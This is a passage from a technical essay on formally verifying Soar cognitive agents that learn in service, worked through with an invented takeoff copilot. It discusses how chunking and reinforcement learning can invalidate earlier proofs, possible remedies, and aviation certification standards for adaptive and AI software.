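In Soar, a designer has to turn on chunking and reinforcement learning. Both are off by default, according to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the manual's chapter on chunking, and *rl*, the reference page for the reinforcement-learning command. The *rl* command also has an optional setting that deletes chunks the agent has not used often or recently enough, so a rule base can shrink as well as grow. Reinforcement learning can add rules too. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* describes templates from which the architecture generates a new rule each time the agent meets a new combination of values.

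Memories can alter behaviour without any change to the rules. Laird explains that when several stored facts fit a lookup, Soar favours those the agent has used recently and often. Suppose the copilot looks up V1 without naming the runway, and its semantic memory holds 140 knots for a short runway and 155 for a long one. After a month of flights from the long runway, the copilot may recall 155 on the short one and call "abandon" at 150 knots. The stored facts have not changed, only how recently and often they were used. A model that treats V1 as a constant leaves out this change in behaviour.

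### Why the proof expires

Let R be the rule base that the engineers verified and R′ the rule base after learning. The argument against relying on the old proof is short:

1. The proof shows that every run of an agent with rules R has a certain property.
2. An agent with rules R′ can have runs that an agent with rules R does not.
3. Therefore the proof does not show that every run of the agent with rules R′ has the property.

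Once an agent has learned during operation, the earlier verification evidence no longer applies to it. The changed agent may still be safe, or even safer than before, but someone has to show that.

In ordinary logic, a new axiom never cancels an old theorem, so one might expect a new rule to leave old behaviour alone. Soar does not work like that, because rules compete through the operators they propose. Suppose the two-rule copilot gains this third rule:

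- **Learned rule:** if the aircraft is on its takeoff roll and an engine has failed, propose *abandon takeoff*.

The learned rule doesn't test speed, so at 150 knots it proposes *abandon takeoff* while the continue rule proposes *continue takeoff*. No preference ranks the two proposals, so the copilot reaches an impasse and stays silent, where before learning the rule it correctly called "continue".

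It does more damage in a copilot that works out its calls by reasoning. Such a copilot might have no top-level rules for engine failure. When an engine fails, no rule proposes an operator, so Soar opens a subgoal, where other rules compare the speed with V1 and return the right proposal. Checking a model of this copilot that includes the subgoal would show that it calls "abandon" only below 140 knots. Then an engine fails at 120 knots, the copilot correctly calls "abandon", and chunking stores the learned rule above. On a later flight, an engine fails at 150 knots, with too little runway left to stop. The learned rule matches and proposes the only candidate, so no impasse occurs, Soar opens no subgoal, and the copilot calls "abandon" without comparing the speed with V1.

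### How chunking can lose the speed test

The faulty rule can arise from subgoal rules that are all correct. Suppose the reasoning copilot has these, and that the first two apply only on the takeoff roll:

- If an engine has failed, propose *advise abandon*.
- If an engine has failed, propose *advise continue*.
- If the speed is below 140 knots, prefer *advise abandon*.
- If the speed is 140 knots or more, prefer *advise continue*.
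- If *advise abandon* is selected, propose *abandon takeoff* in the state above.
- If *advise continue* is selected, propose *continue takeoff* in the state above.

With an engine failure at 120 knots, chunking proceeds as follows.

1. **Recording.** Each time a rule fires in the subgoal, Soar records which facts it matched and the conditions that they met.
2. **Detecting a result.** The fifth rule attaches a proposal to the state above. Soar treats this as a result and starts to build a new rule, with the proposal as its action.
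3. **Tracing back.** The fifth rule tested whether *advise abandon* was selected. That fact belongs to the subgoal, so Soar goes back to the rule that proposed the operator. This rule tested the takeoff roll and the engine failure, which belong to the state above, so both become conditions of the new rule.
4. **Generalising.** Soar replaces references to particular objects with variables where the reasoning did not depend on them, and carries over any limits on values that it met while tracing back.
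5. **Adding the rule.** The new rule goes straight into procedural memory, with no pause for anyone to inspect it.

The speed test was in the third rule, which only helped to choose between the two pieces of advice. By default, Soar does not trace back through such rules. The manual calls their contents operator-selection knowledge, and the `add-osk` setting makes chunking include it. With that setting on, the trace would reach the third rule, and the learned rule would require a speed below 140 knots.

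The default reflects an old convention for writing Soar agents, which was that preferences inside a subgoal should speed up the search without affecting whether its result was correct. A summary of the reasoning could therefore leave them out. Soar's manual acknowledges that designers do not always follow this convention, and gives the extra computation as one reason the setting is off. A designer who knows the convention can avoid the fault by moving the speed tests into the first two rules. But a reviewer who reads the six rules and watches the copilot make correct calls has no reason to suspect them.

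### Other ways to learn a wrong rule

The manual defines a correct chunk by a thought experiment. If Soar stopped the chunk from firing, the agent should open a subgoal, repeat the earlier reasoning and reach exactly the same results. A chunk is over-general if it can apply in situations where that reasoning would never have happened. Several patterns besides missing preferences can produce incorrect chunks:

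- **Testing for something absent.** Suppose one subgoal rule writes the note "past V1" when the speed is high enough, and another advises abandoning if there is no such note. Soar cannot trace why a note is missing, so it drops that condition, and the copilot again learns to abandon at any speed.
- **Using a recalled memory.** Suppose the subgoal recalls from semantic memory that the runway is dry and relies on this in its advice. Soar counts a fact recalled directly into the subgoal as local, so the learned rule does not test for a dry runway and will also fire on a wet one.
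- **Merging several matches.** Suppose a subgoal rule notes "some engine has failed". Two failed engines produce one note and one proposal. The learned rule can match once for each engine and propose *abandon takeoff* twice, which causes an impasse between two operators with the same name.

Soar has a filter that stops it learning from reasoning that fits the first pattern. The filter is off by default because it would prevent all learning in some agents. The manual lists it as the only filter of its kind available in version 9.6.0, although chunking also doesn't build a rule when an operator in the subgoal was selected at random or by numeric values.

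Laird describes the current version of chunking as ensuring that learned rules are correct relative to the reasoning behind them, and general without being over-general. The exceptions in the manual make this claim too strong for an agent on default settings. The current version can greatly reduce the number of rules an agent learns. An arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 narrow rules under Soar 9.4 learned only 8 under Soar 9.6. An engineer would much rather review 8 rules, but each of them applies to far more situations, so a mistake in one also affects more situations.

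### The objection that chunking adds nothing new

One defense of chunking is that it only stores conclusions the agent could already reach. If the verified agent would have concluded "abandon" in a subgoal, the agent with the chunk gives the same answer sooner, so the proof should still apply.

This is right under three conditions, which an engineer could try to meet. The chunk must be correct in the manual's sense, in every situation where it can match. The facts and rules behind the original reasoning must not have changed since. The original proof must also cover reasoning in subgoals. This last condition is demanding. The translation of the 15-rule copilot into Uppaal left subgoals out, so a chunk learned by such an agent stores behaviour that was never in the model.

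The property also must not depend on timing. A chunk can replace hundreds of rule firings with one, which helps the agent meet deadlines but can also change the order of events. If the copilot used to make a routine airspeed call while still reasoning about the engine, after learning the chunk it may make the engine call first.

Learning can also add knowledge that the agent did not already have. Rosenbloom (1990) distinguished reasoning only from things an agent believes from reasoning that includes things it does not yet believe. In the first case, learning is close to partial evaluation, a standard technique for working out part of a program in advance. In the second, the examples the agent meets can raise its belief in something, and storing the result adds knowledge. Rosenbloom used chunking with this second kind of reasoning to make Soar learn by rote and generalise from several examples.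 A copilot might be able to form the idea that a certain vibration means a burst tyre, along with many other ideas about vibrations, without acting on any of them. If a pilot's remark then leads it to store that idea as a rule, it will do something it would not have done before.

So the objection holds for a closed agent whose chunks are correct and whose subgoals the engineers have verified, but not for one that learns from people, sensors or other software.

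### A reward that reverses a choice

Reinforcement learning can change what the copilot says even when every rule keeps the same conditions. Suppose the designer lets the copilot propose both operators whenever an engine fails below V1 and leaves the choice to numeric values, which start at 2 for *abandon takeoff* and 1 for *continue takeoff*. Soar's default method, called Sarsa, changes the value of the operator just used by

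δ = α[r + γQ′ − Q],

where Q is that operator's current value, r is the reward, and Q′ is the value of the next operator chosen by learned values. The learning rate α is 0.3 by default and the discount γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, is 0.9.

At 60 knots, a faulty sensor reports an engine failure. The copilot calls "abandon", and the pilot, who can see that both engines are running, presses a "disagree" button worth a reward of −3. If the next operator has a value of 0, then

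δ = 0.3 × [−3 + 0.9 × 0 − 2] = −1.5,

and the value of *abandon takeoff* falls from 2 to 0.5. *Continue takeoff*, still at 1, now has the higher value.

The pilot was right to disagree, but the rule that holds the value tests only for an engine failure below V1, so the same value applies when an engine really fails at 130 knots. A copilot that always picks the higher value will now call "continue". With the probabilistic selection method described earlier and a temperature of 1, the single button press raises the chance of "continue" from 27% to 62%. The effect could be larger if a programming error leaves the reward in working memory, because Soar counts it again on every cycle it stays there.

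The effect on the earlier proof depends on how the model handled the choice between operators. If the engineer saw that 2 is more than 1 and built a model that always selects *abandon takeoff*, the model could pass the check and then become wrong after one update. If the model allowed either operator, the check would have failed from the start, with a run in which the copilot calls "continue" below V1. The designer would then have known that safety depended on two numbers.

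This is simple to fix because Soar uses numeric values only when the other preferences have not decided the choice. If an ordinary rule ranks *abandon takeoff* higher whenever the speed is below V1, the numbers have no effect there. Laird recommends fixed rules for known dangers and learned values where the designer is uncertain. The urban copilot that learns its pilot's wishes is designed this way.

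### Learning first, then verifying and freezing

The most direct remedy is to let the agent learn before it enters service, verify the resulting rule base, and switch learning off. The proof then applies to the rules the agent uses in service.

In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation* (2021), Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues tried the first two steps on an uncrewed cargo aircraft. From 29 incident reports about arrivals at Charlotte airport, they extracted 99 descriptions of what pilots do to keep ordinary flights safe. They sorted these into 19 strategies, such as preparing an alternative plan and deciding what should trigger it, and used the strategies to write and classify the agent's Soar rules and to guide what it learned.

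The agent takes over when the aircraft loses its radio link to the ground station. Its written plan depends on what lies below:

| Area below | Timer | Action if the link does not return |
|---|---|---|
| Populated to lightly populated | 1 minute | Return to base |
| Lightly populated | 8 minutes | Return to base |
| Unpopulated | 1 minute | Descend and hold course, to try to regain the link |

Over a lightly populated area, the first two rows both apply, so the agent has to choose between turning back soon and giving the link more time. It can learn how to make this choice. The safety limit is that the aircraft must not fly over a populated area for more than one minute without a link.

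According to the study, the agent learned to use additional timers of two and four minutes, and to prefer shorter timers to longer ones. The study prints one chunk for the four-minute timer and another for the preference, but the two are identical. Both make the agent prefer an operator with a two-minute timer to one with a four-minute timer, and neither creates a timer, so the printed evidence covers only the preference. Neogi and colleagues interpret the preference as a tendency to check more often what the aircraft is flying over. The chunk tests only the two timer lengths, so this interpretation depends on how the rest of the agent works.

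After the agent had learned, the team translated it into Uppaal and checked six requirements. Five concern the written plan, for example that the agent starts a timer when the link fails. The sixth requires learned rules to resolve ties between operators. For this one, the team checked separately that a tie occurs and that the agent resolves it by selecting the best learned solution. On a laptop, the first check took 1.2 seconds on average and the second 20.9 seconds, with a maximum of 24 seconds in 100 runs.

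This demonstrates that engineers can include chunks in a model and verify them like other rules, but it is weaker evidence that the learned behaviour was safe. The one-minute limit is not among the six requirements. The closest, the fifth, requires the agent to turn the aircraft round in an emergency, such as a one-minute timer expiring over a populated area. It does not cover an aircraft that enters a populated area with a two- or four-minute timer still running, and learning introduced those timers. One of the printed hand-written rules starts a two-minute timer when the aircraft is over a fully populated area or will soon reach one. Whether the agent could then exceed the limit depends on its other rules.

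The requirements overlap in the same way as the plan. As worded in English, the second requirement calls for the first row of the table over lightly populated areas and the third calls for the second row, so an agent could satisfy both only by starting one after the other. The study presents its run times as showing that the approach scales, but times for a single agent do not show how run time would grow with a larger agent.

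To freeze the agent, the engineer has to turn off both chunking and reinforcement learning, and either fix the contents of the memories or restart every flight from the verified copy, so that recent use cannot change what the agent recalls. With chunking off, Soar still builds a temporary rule, called a justification, whenever a subgoal returns a result. A justification can omit a speed test for the same reason a chunk can, but Soar deletes it as soon as its conditions stop matching, so the error cannot last until another flight.

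Freezing stops the agent from adapting. This matters little for a copilot that follows written procedures, but it would defeat the purpose of a copilot meant to learn each pilot's habits.

### Verifying again after each change

Engineers could instead let the agent keep learning and repeat the check whenever its knowledge changes. They already have the translator, the model checker and the formulas, so repeating the check mostly takes computing time.

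Soar uses each new rule, or chunk, as soon as it creates it. To verify new rules before use, the agent would have to hold them until they passed a check. If that check took 21 seconds, like the slower one in the air-cargo study, an aircraft gaining four knots a second would accelerate by 84 knots in that time, which is most of a takeoff roll. Soar has a command that stops the agent after each learning episode, but it exists for debugging, and a copilot cannot stop during takeoff. The agent could instead collect candidate rules in flight, and engineers could check them on the ground overnight.

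Repeating the verification after every change is feasible for chunks, which may be rare once an agent has some experience, but much less feasible for the other kinds of learning. Numeric values can change every time the agent uses them, and with episodic memory Soar stores a new episode after every decision, so this policy would require a new proof several times a second. A fleet multiplies the work, because a hundred aircraft that learn separately will soon have a hundred different rule bases. When a check fails, somebody also has to find out whether the new rule, the translation or an old requirement caused the failure.

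The repeated check also has every weakness of the first one. If the translator ignores preferences, it will ignore learned preferences too, so a chunk that reverses a choice will pass the check.

### Proving in advance that learning cannot break a property

The third approach is to prove that the property holds for every rule base R′ that R can become through changes in C, the set of changes that learning may make. The engineer then needs no later check, provided that learning stays within C.

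Accounting for learned changes to numeric values in verification can be easy. A model that allows the agent to select any operator left after the other preferences are applied covers every possible set of values. For example, if the copilot has the fixed rule that ranks *abandon takeoff* over *continue takeoff* at speeds below V1, the proof that it never selects *continue takeoff* at those speeds still holds after any number of rewards.

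Chunking is harder, because a new rule can in principle have any conditions and many kinds of action. But Soar offers a useful tool in its "prohibit" preference, which removes an operator from consideration however strongly other preferences favour it. If another rule requires the same operator, the result is an impasse. The designer could add two guards:

- If the speed is 140 knots or more, prohibit *abandon takeoff*.
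- If the speed is below 140 knots, prohibit *continue takeoff*.

At 150 knots, the reasoning copilot's faulty learned rule still proposes *abandon takeoff*, but the first guard removes that proposal, leaving no candidates. Soar then opens a subgoal in which the old reasoning compares the speed with V1, and the copilot correctly calls "continue", though a little late.

The guards support a proof only if learning cannot bypass them. A learned rule must not write to the speech buffer except by applying one of the two operators, alter the recorded speed, propose an old action under a new name, or bring forward a call that Soar selected before the speed changed. A simple program could inspect each new rule's actions and reject any rule that breaks the first three restrictions. Checking the last would require a model of the decision cycle because it concerns timing.

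Even then, the guards only prevent calls. A learned rule that proposes an unrelated operator, with no ranking against *continue takeoff*, can still cause a tie and leave the pilot without advice. Advance proof therefore works much better for requirements that the agent must never do something than for requirements that it must always do something in time. A runtime monitor can detect a missing call during operation, but this doesn't prove in advance that the agent will make the call.

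A designer could combine these approaches by freezing the rules that make takeoff calls, proving in advance that changing numbers cannot affect them, and collecting other chunks for checking on the ground. I expect most practical designs to look like this, since few agents need to learn about everything.

### Language models as a source of new rules

In recent projects, agents also change because a language model supplies them with knowledge while they run. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot built around a Soar agent. The agent uses a language model to translate a person's words into symbols and to provide common-sense knowledge. It learns about the situation from the person, the model's output and its own experience, with the aim of becoming more autonomous as it works.

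*Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024) goes further and has the language model write rules, though its agent is programmed in Python instead of Soar. After the agent chooses an action, the language model uses the history of that choice to write a specific rule in English, then generalizes the parts that could be broader. A rule for finding an egg in a kitchen can become a rule for finding any object in any room. The language model then turns the rule into code, which the agent loads while running.

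Chunking and the language model both generalise from a single case. Soar keeps the conditions that the recorded reasoning depended on, apart from the known exceptions, while the language model keeps those it classifies as relevant. When the language model drops a condition that tests speed, there may be no setting to correct and no trace that explains the omission.

Running new rules before accepting them catches some mistakes. In *NL2GenSym*, one language model writes Soar rules from an English description, Soar executes them, and a second model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements. The best rules go into a library of examples for the next round. The system was tested on the water-jug puzzle, where the agent must measure out an amount such as one litre using jugs of five and three litres. It generated working rules more than 86% of the time, and its improved rules solved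 the puzzle in about twice the minimum number of decision cycles.

That is a good result for a puzzle in which a wrong move only wastes time. It provides little evidence about a copilot in service, and running the agent is still only a form of testing. The rule "if the engine fails, abandon the takeoff" would pass every trial in which the engine failed below 140 knots, and it would look simpler than the correct rule.

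Language models also weaken the defence that chunking only stores what the agent could already work out. Suppose the copilot asks a language model whether a burst tyre at 120 knots is a reason to stop, and stores the answer in semantic memory. Later it recalls the answer in a subgoal, acts on it and forms a chunk. Since Soar treats the recalled answer as local, the chunk contains the answer's consequence but no condition that refers to the answer. If the answer was wrong and engineers later correct the stored fact, the chunk still fires as before.

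Soar's manual describes this separation as useful for agents that learn from instruction, because otherwise they would need the same instruction each time. It also warns that "it is very easy to learn over-general chunks" this way, and advises designers to make the subgoal's rules also test matching facts about the current situation. For a safety-critical agent, designers would also need to record which chunks depended on which replies, so that withdrawing a bad reply also withdraws the rules built on it.

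## What aviation certification requires of adaptive software

Aviation authorities approve software on the premise that engineers can specify its correct behaviour, predict it and verify it before operation. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch et al., 2016) notes that a system that learns in service can violate this premise. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer et al., 2015) reports a survey by Rockwell Collins and SIFT for NASA, which found serious barriers to certifying both adaptive control and artificial intelligence because current processes expect a complete specification in advance.

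### From safety assessment to test coverage

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. RTCA, a US association of aviation organisations, published it in December 2011. Its supplements cover model-based development (DO-331), object-oriented programs (DO-332) and formal methods (DO-333), and a companion document covers the tools engineers use (DO-330). The FAA treats the standard as one acceptable way of complying with its regulations, and a company may propose another. However, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) observed that nobody had defined an alternative to the previous edition, DO-178B, so developers generally treated it as compulsory.

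For the invented takeoff copilot, the chain of evidence would run as follows.

1. **Safety assessment.** Engineers list the ways in which the copilot could endanger the aircraft, such as calling "abandon" above V1, and rate how severe each would be. The worst rating sets the assurance level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). A human pilot has the controls, so the copilot might end up below level A, but this example assumes A.
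2. **Requirements.** The safety assessment and the system design produce high-level software requirements, such as "call 'abandon' whenever an engine fails below V1". Engineers break these down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from.
3. **Code.** Every requirement must trace to the code that implements it, and all the code must trace back to a requirement. The backward trace exposes functions that nobody asked for.
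4. **Tests.** Engineers derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and write down the expected result of each.
5. **Coverage.** Engineers measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unwanted function.

Level A requires test coverage strict enough to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The abandon rule has three conditions, so it needs four tests.

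| Test | On takeoff roll? | Engine failed? | Speed | Should the rule propose *abandon takeoff*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 120 knots | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | 120 knots | no |
| 3 | yes | no | 120 knots | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | 150 knots | no |

At level C, where the tests only have to run every statement, test 1 would be enough.

Soar complicates the measurement of test coverage because its rules are data that the Soar program reads. Tests could cover every line of that program without the abandon rule ever firing. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) describes the same problem for neural networks. A company could develop the network's "engine" to level A of DO-178B and still not know what the control system would do, because that behaviour comes from what the network has learned.

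DO-178C has objectives for data files that accompany a program, and engineers could apply them to a file of rules. They would also have to produce the whole chain of evidence for Soar itself, which would also be on board.

### Where a learned rule breaks the chain

Suppose the copilot passes all of this and then, in service, learns the over-general rule that proposes *abandon takeoff* after any engine failure, whatever the speed. The rule is not based on any requirement, and no reviewer has read it. Test 4 would expose it, but the engineers ran that test before the rule existed. The new rule also takes up memory and matching time, so it can invalidate the worst-case timing the engineers established.

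Under ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, an engineer who proposes a change to an approved system first analyses its effect on the original safety assessment, and the regulations class the change as minor or major. A software copilot that adds a rule during takeoff changes the system when no engineer is there to do this analysis.

Jacklin went through DO-178B to see where adaptive flight control would have trouble. Of the 25 topics in his summary, he marked six as harder than for ordinary software:

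- performance requirements
- software requirements
- the verification plan
- test cases
- life-cycle data
- the plan for certification itself

The underlying problem was defining requirements. Engineers can specify a conventional controller's requirements using well-known measures of stability, but they often know only roughly what an adaptive controller should do.

Jacklin reports that some developers, however, said existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. He agreed that a company could write all the documents. But the standard doesn't define when a verification plan is good enough, so the FAA and the engineers it designates have to judge. They had no precedent to guide them, because no adaptive flight control system had yet been certified for civil airspace.

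### The 2016 study

The FAA sponsored the study by Wilkinson and colleagues at NASA Langley and Honeywell, but it carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Wilkinson and colleagues define an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback to achieve a goal when the system or its environment changes. A controller that looks up its settings in a table by airspeed does not count, because engineers worked out every entry beforehand. The definition includes systems that adapt only during design, before engineers freeze them, as well as those that adapt periodically or continuously in service.

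Soar's reinforcement learning fits this definition, since rewards are feedback. Chunking fits less well, because Soar stores the result of its reasoning without measuring whether it worked. Both fit the definition from Alexander and colleagues, who call a system adaptive if nobody can predict its behaviour from the initial software design, the current and recent inputs, and the state of the hardware. A copilot whose decision today depends on a rule it learned last month is adaptive by that definition.

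Wilkinson and colleagues worked through the objectives of DO-178C for one example system. They expected particular difficulty with these tasks:

- preserving safety properties while breaking requirements down
- showing by traces that the software has no unintended functions
- establishing the worst-case use of time and memory
- predicting the correct result of a test, which depends on what the system has learned so far
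- measuring how completely the tests cover the states that learning can produce

Conformance to coding standards, by contrast, might be no harder than usual. Wilkinson and colleagues ran out of resources before they finished the table. They also disagree with Jacklin on traceability and tool qualification, which he had marked as no harder than for ordinary software. The example of a chunking agent supports their view on traceability. An engineer might use Soar's record of the reasoning to trace a chunk to the rules behind it, but in the copilot's case all those rules were correct and the chunk was still wrong.

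Their example was a flight controller. It continually estimates the best settings from the aircraft's response, but it applies them only after a trigger such as a pilot's command or a failure. Two safety requirements apply from the start. The settings must stay within ranges that guarantee stability, and the control error must shrink to nearly zero in a limited time.

The study uses this example to derive limits on when and how far a system may adapt. Requirements should state when adaptation may take effect, confine each learned value to a range that engineers can verify, and specify how the system detects a breach and what it falls back to. The controller should also stop learning when its inputs contain little but noise. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that switching suddenly into or out of adaptive control can be dangerous, and suggest making the transition gradual.

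### Two techniques that did not exist

Even with these limits, a learned setting can take infinitely many values, so testing alone cannot cover them. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted two techniques that they said were not known at the time. One would group learned states into a manageable number of equivalence classes, whose members engineers can treat alike. The other would measure how much of the space of learned states verification had covered, as structural coverage does for code.

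For the copilot, these techniques would have to group learned values the way testers already group its inputs. Testers can treat all speeds below 140 knots as one case because they have the same effect on the copilot's original rules. Learned values can be grouped if the copilot always selects the operator with the higher value, because the infinitely many pairs of values then form three classes: *abandon takeoff* is higher, *continue takeoff* is higher, or they are equal. With Soar's probabilistic selection, any change in the difference between the values changes the odds, so this grouping fails unless the designer sets a limit on the acceptable risk.

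Chunks are harder to group. Suppose each learned rule proposes one of the two operators and can test three yes-or-no facts: whether the aircraft is on its takeoff roll, whether an engine has failed and whether the speed is below V1. A rule can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so there are 3³ × 2 = 54 possible rules and 2⁵⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, possible sets of rules.

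Many of those sets behave identically. In each of the 2³ = 8 situations, a set proposes neither operator, only the first, only the second, or both. If duplicate proposals count as one, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 classes of sets that behave the same way. A computer could check every class, and engineers could measure coverage by counting the classes checked. With ten facts instead of three, however, there are 4¹⁰²⁴ classes, a number with 617 digits. Engineers would then need to prove properties of whole families of classes or tightly restrict what the agent can learn.

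### What carries over to a rule-based agent

According to the study, its recommendations should apply beyond the controller it analysed. Some carry over to Soar, but much more easily to its numeric values than to its chunks.

| Proposal for the controller | Soar's learned numeric values | Chunking |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each learned value in a verified range | Set upper and lower limits | A rule has no range, so restrict its conditions and actions instead |
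| Adapt only when triggered | Allow updates only in chosen phases of flight | Allow new rules only in chosen phases of flight |
| Detect a breach and fall back | Restore the verified values | Remove the new rules |
| Prove that learning is stable and converges | Possible in some cases, though values can settle on a bad choice | No clear counterpart |

The warning about sudden switches also applies to the copilot. If it calls "abandon" because of a learned rule and then reverts to its verified rules, it may call "continue" while the pilot is braking.

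Wilkinson and colleagues excluded genetic algorithms and self-modifying programs from their study because both seemed extremely difficult to model. Chunking, which adds new rules to a Soar agent, is more like self-modification than like a controller tuning a few numbers. The study's findings therefore give some support for a Soar agent that adjusts bounded values, but very little for one that learns new rules.

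Alexander and colleagues proposed a method that may be more useful here. It validates an adaptive controller "back to back" with a conventional one by comparing the two wherever the conventional one already works. Engineers could likewise run the learning copilot beside its frozen original and investigate every difference in their calls. This comparison requires no theory of convergence, but it has the usual limits of testing. The 2007 survey behind the proposal found no substantive work on certifying software agents for flight.

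Freezing the agent before it enters service makes certification easier, but Wilkinson and colleagues still want evidence that learning is disabled and cannot start by accident. They also report that aviation already safely uses advisory expert systems that automate known procedures. A frozen copilot with rules taken from a checklist is much more like those systems than like an adaptive controller.

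### Whether the existing framework is enough

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that their methods fit the current framework and that "no major change need be contemplated". They still want some changes, including guidance on safety cases in ARP4761, the standard for safety assessment, and more emphasis on mathematical analysis and less on testing. They also admit that some of the necessary tools did not exist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues are more guarded in the conference paper from their NASA survey (2015), which offers strategies that "may make it possible" to overcome the difficulties.

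Pyrgies (2020) makes the boldest claim. In *Towards DO-178C Certification of Adaptive Learning UAV Agents Designed with a Cognitive Architecture*, he argues that the current process can certify a drone agent that is built with a cognitive architecture and learns from experience, provided that its developers use a qualified tool (DO-330), model-based development (DO-331) and formal methods (DO-333). He planned a case study of an agent on board a drone that would neutralise rogue drones near civil airports, followed by a field test.

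The article is a plan for a dissertation that Pyrgies intended to finish by the end of 2022. There is no obvious sign that he completed the case study, though he may have done so without publishing it widely. Until results appear, his claim about certification is a hypothesis and cannot serve as a precedent.

SAE International, which publishes ARP4754A, formed a joint committee with EUROCAE, its European counterpart, in 2019. The committee's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, aims to explain how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI in these systems. An FAA page on machine learning likewise states that the safety of such systems cannot rest on traditional design assurance.

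These positions conflict less than their wording suggests, because they concern different systems. If engineers can prove that every state the agent could learn satisfies the requirements, they have specified, predicted and verified its behaviour before operation, and DO-178C would need no exception for learning. Without that proof, the supplements are not enough, because DO-333 explains how to use a proof as evidence but cannot supply one. Such a proof was plausible for the controller in the 2016 study, using numerical limits and an established theory of stability. For a Soar agent, the proof would have to show that no chunk could bypass the designer's guards.

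### The FAA's line between learned and learning systems

The main distinction in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which FAA slides (2024) date to August 2024, is between "learned" AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, and "learning" AI, which adapts in the environment where it operates. The FAA wants separate assurance methods for the two. It treats learned AI as the easier case because engineers can assure such a system during design and validation, according to a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. A learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile", according to a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

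The roadmap's section on aircraft certification concerns learned AI. The FAA plans to proceed in steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and it regards small uncrewed aircraft as a good place to gain experience. Pyrgies's proposed drone fits that approach better than a learning copilot on a passenger aircraft would, although intercepting other drones near an airport still carries risk.

The FAA also objects to treating AI as a member of the crew. According to the roadmap, AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions and affect how a pilot works. It also cannot take part in crew resource management, because it cannot be accountable. The urban copilot's designers used crew training as the source for its requirement to wait for the pilot's decision. That requirement would still make sense to the FAA, but as a requirement on an interface, which the designer is responsible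 for meeting.

A US government report published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence. It covers work done between 2021 and 2024.

### Europe and the joint standard in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further towards detailed rules, though they are still proposals. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation.

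According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, NPA 2025-07 covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), and it addresses systems that learn from data by supervised or unsupervised methods. The invented copilot would be Level 1, since it only advises the pilot. But its technique falls outside the proposal, because its hand-written rules did not come from data and neither chunking nor reinforcement learning is one of the named methods.

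EASA began to address that technique in June 2026, with a draft third issue of its *Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which includes rule-based systems such as Soar. It also includes an exploration of Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA took comments until 12 August 2026, so the guidance is still under discussion and is not yet an accepted way to get a Soar agent approved.

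In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks how an operator will detect and manage poor performance or unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper does not state whether a system may learn in service, but it lists configuration control, meaning a strict record of which version is in use, among the evidence for assurance. An agent that rewrites its own rules between flights would make this record hard to keep.

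A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given a target of 31 December 2026. Publication was still unconfirmed in early October 2026.

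The standard may also be of little help for rule-based agents once published. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that aviation is adopting machine learning for problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. A takeoff copilot mostly follows written procedures, so if its rules were fixed, its designers could certify it under DO-178C, provided they also produced the evidence for Soar's own program. If it kept learning in service, they would have to agree on a method with the certification authority case by case, and the authority would have no certified rule-learning agent to compare it with.

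## Agent languages designed for verification

A designer who freezes an agent's rules before deployment gets little benefit from Soar's learning but still has to work around its lack of a formal semantics. The designer could instead write the decision-maker in a language designed with a formal semantics, so that nobody has to reconstruct what its rules mean.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many of these languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms name data structures, so a software copilot "believes" that an engine has failed when its store of beliefs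 contains that statement.

Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen* (2008), presented a BDI language that they had developed partly to test a link between agent programs and a model checker. A Gwendolen programmer writes plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. The two takeoff rules become:

- `+engine_failed : {B takeoff_roll, ~B past_v1} ← call(abandon)`
- `+engine_failed : {B takeoff_roll, B past_v1} ← call(continue)`

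The trigger `+engine_failed` occurs when the agent gains the belief `engine_failed`. The guard in braces lists what the agent must believe (`B`) or not believe (`~B`), and the body lists the steps to carry out. The number 140 no longer appears because a separate program compares the airspeed with V1 and supplies the belief `past_v1`.

### One reasoning cycle

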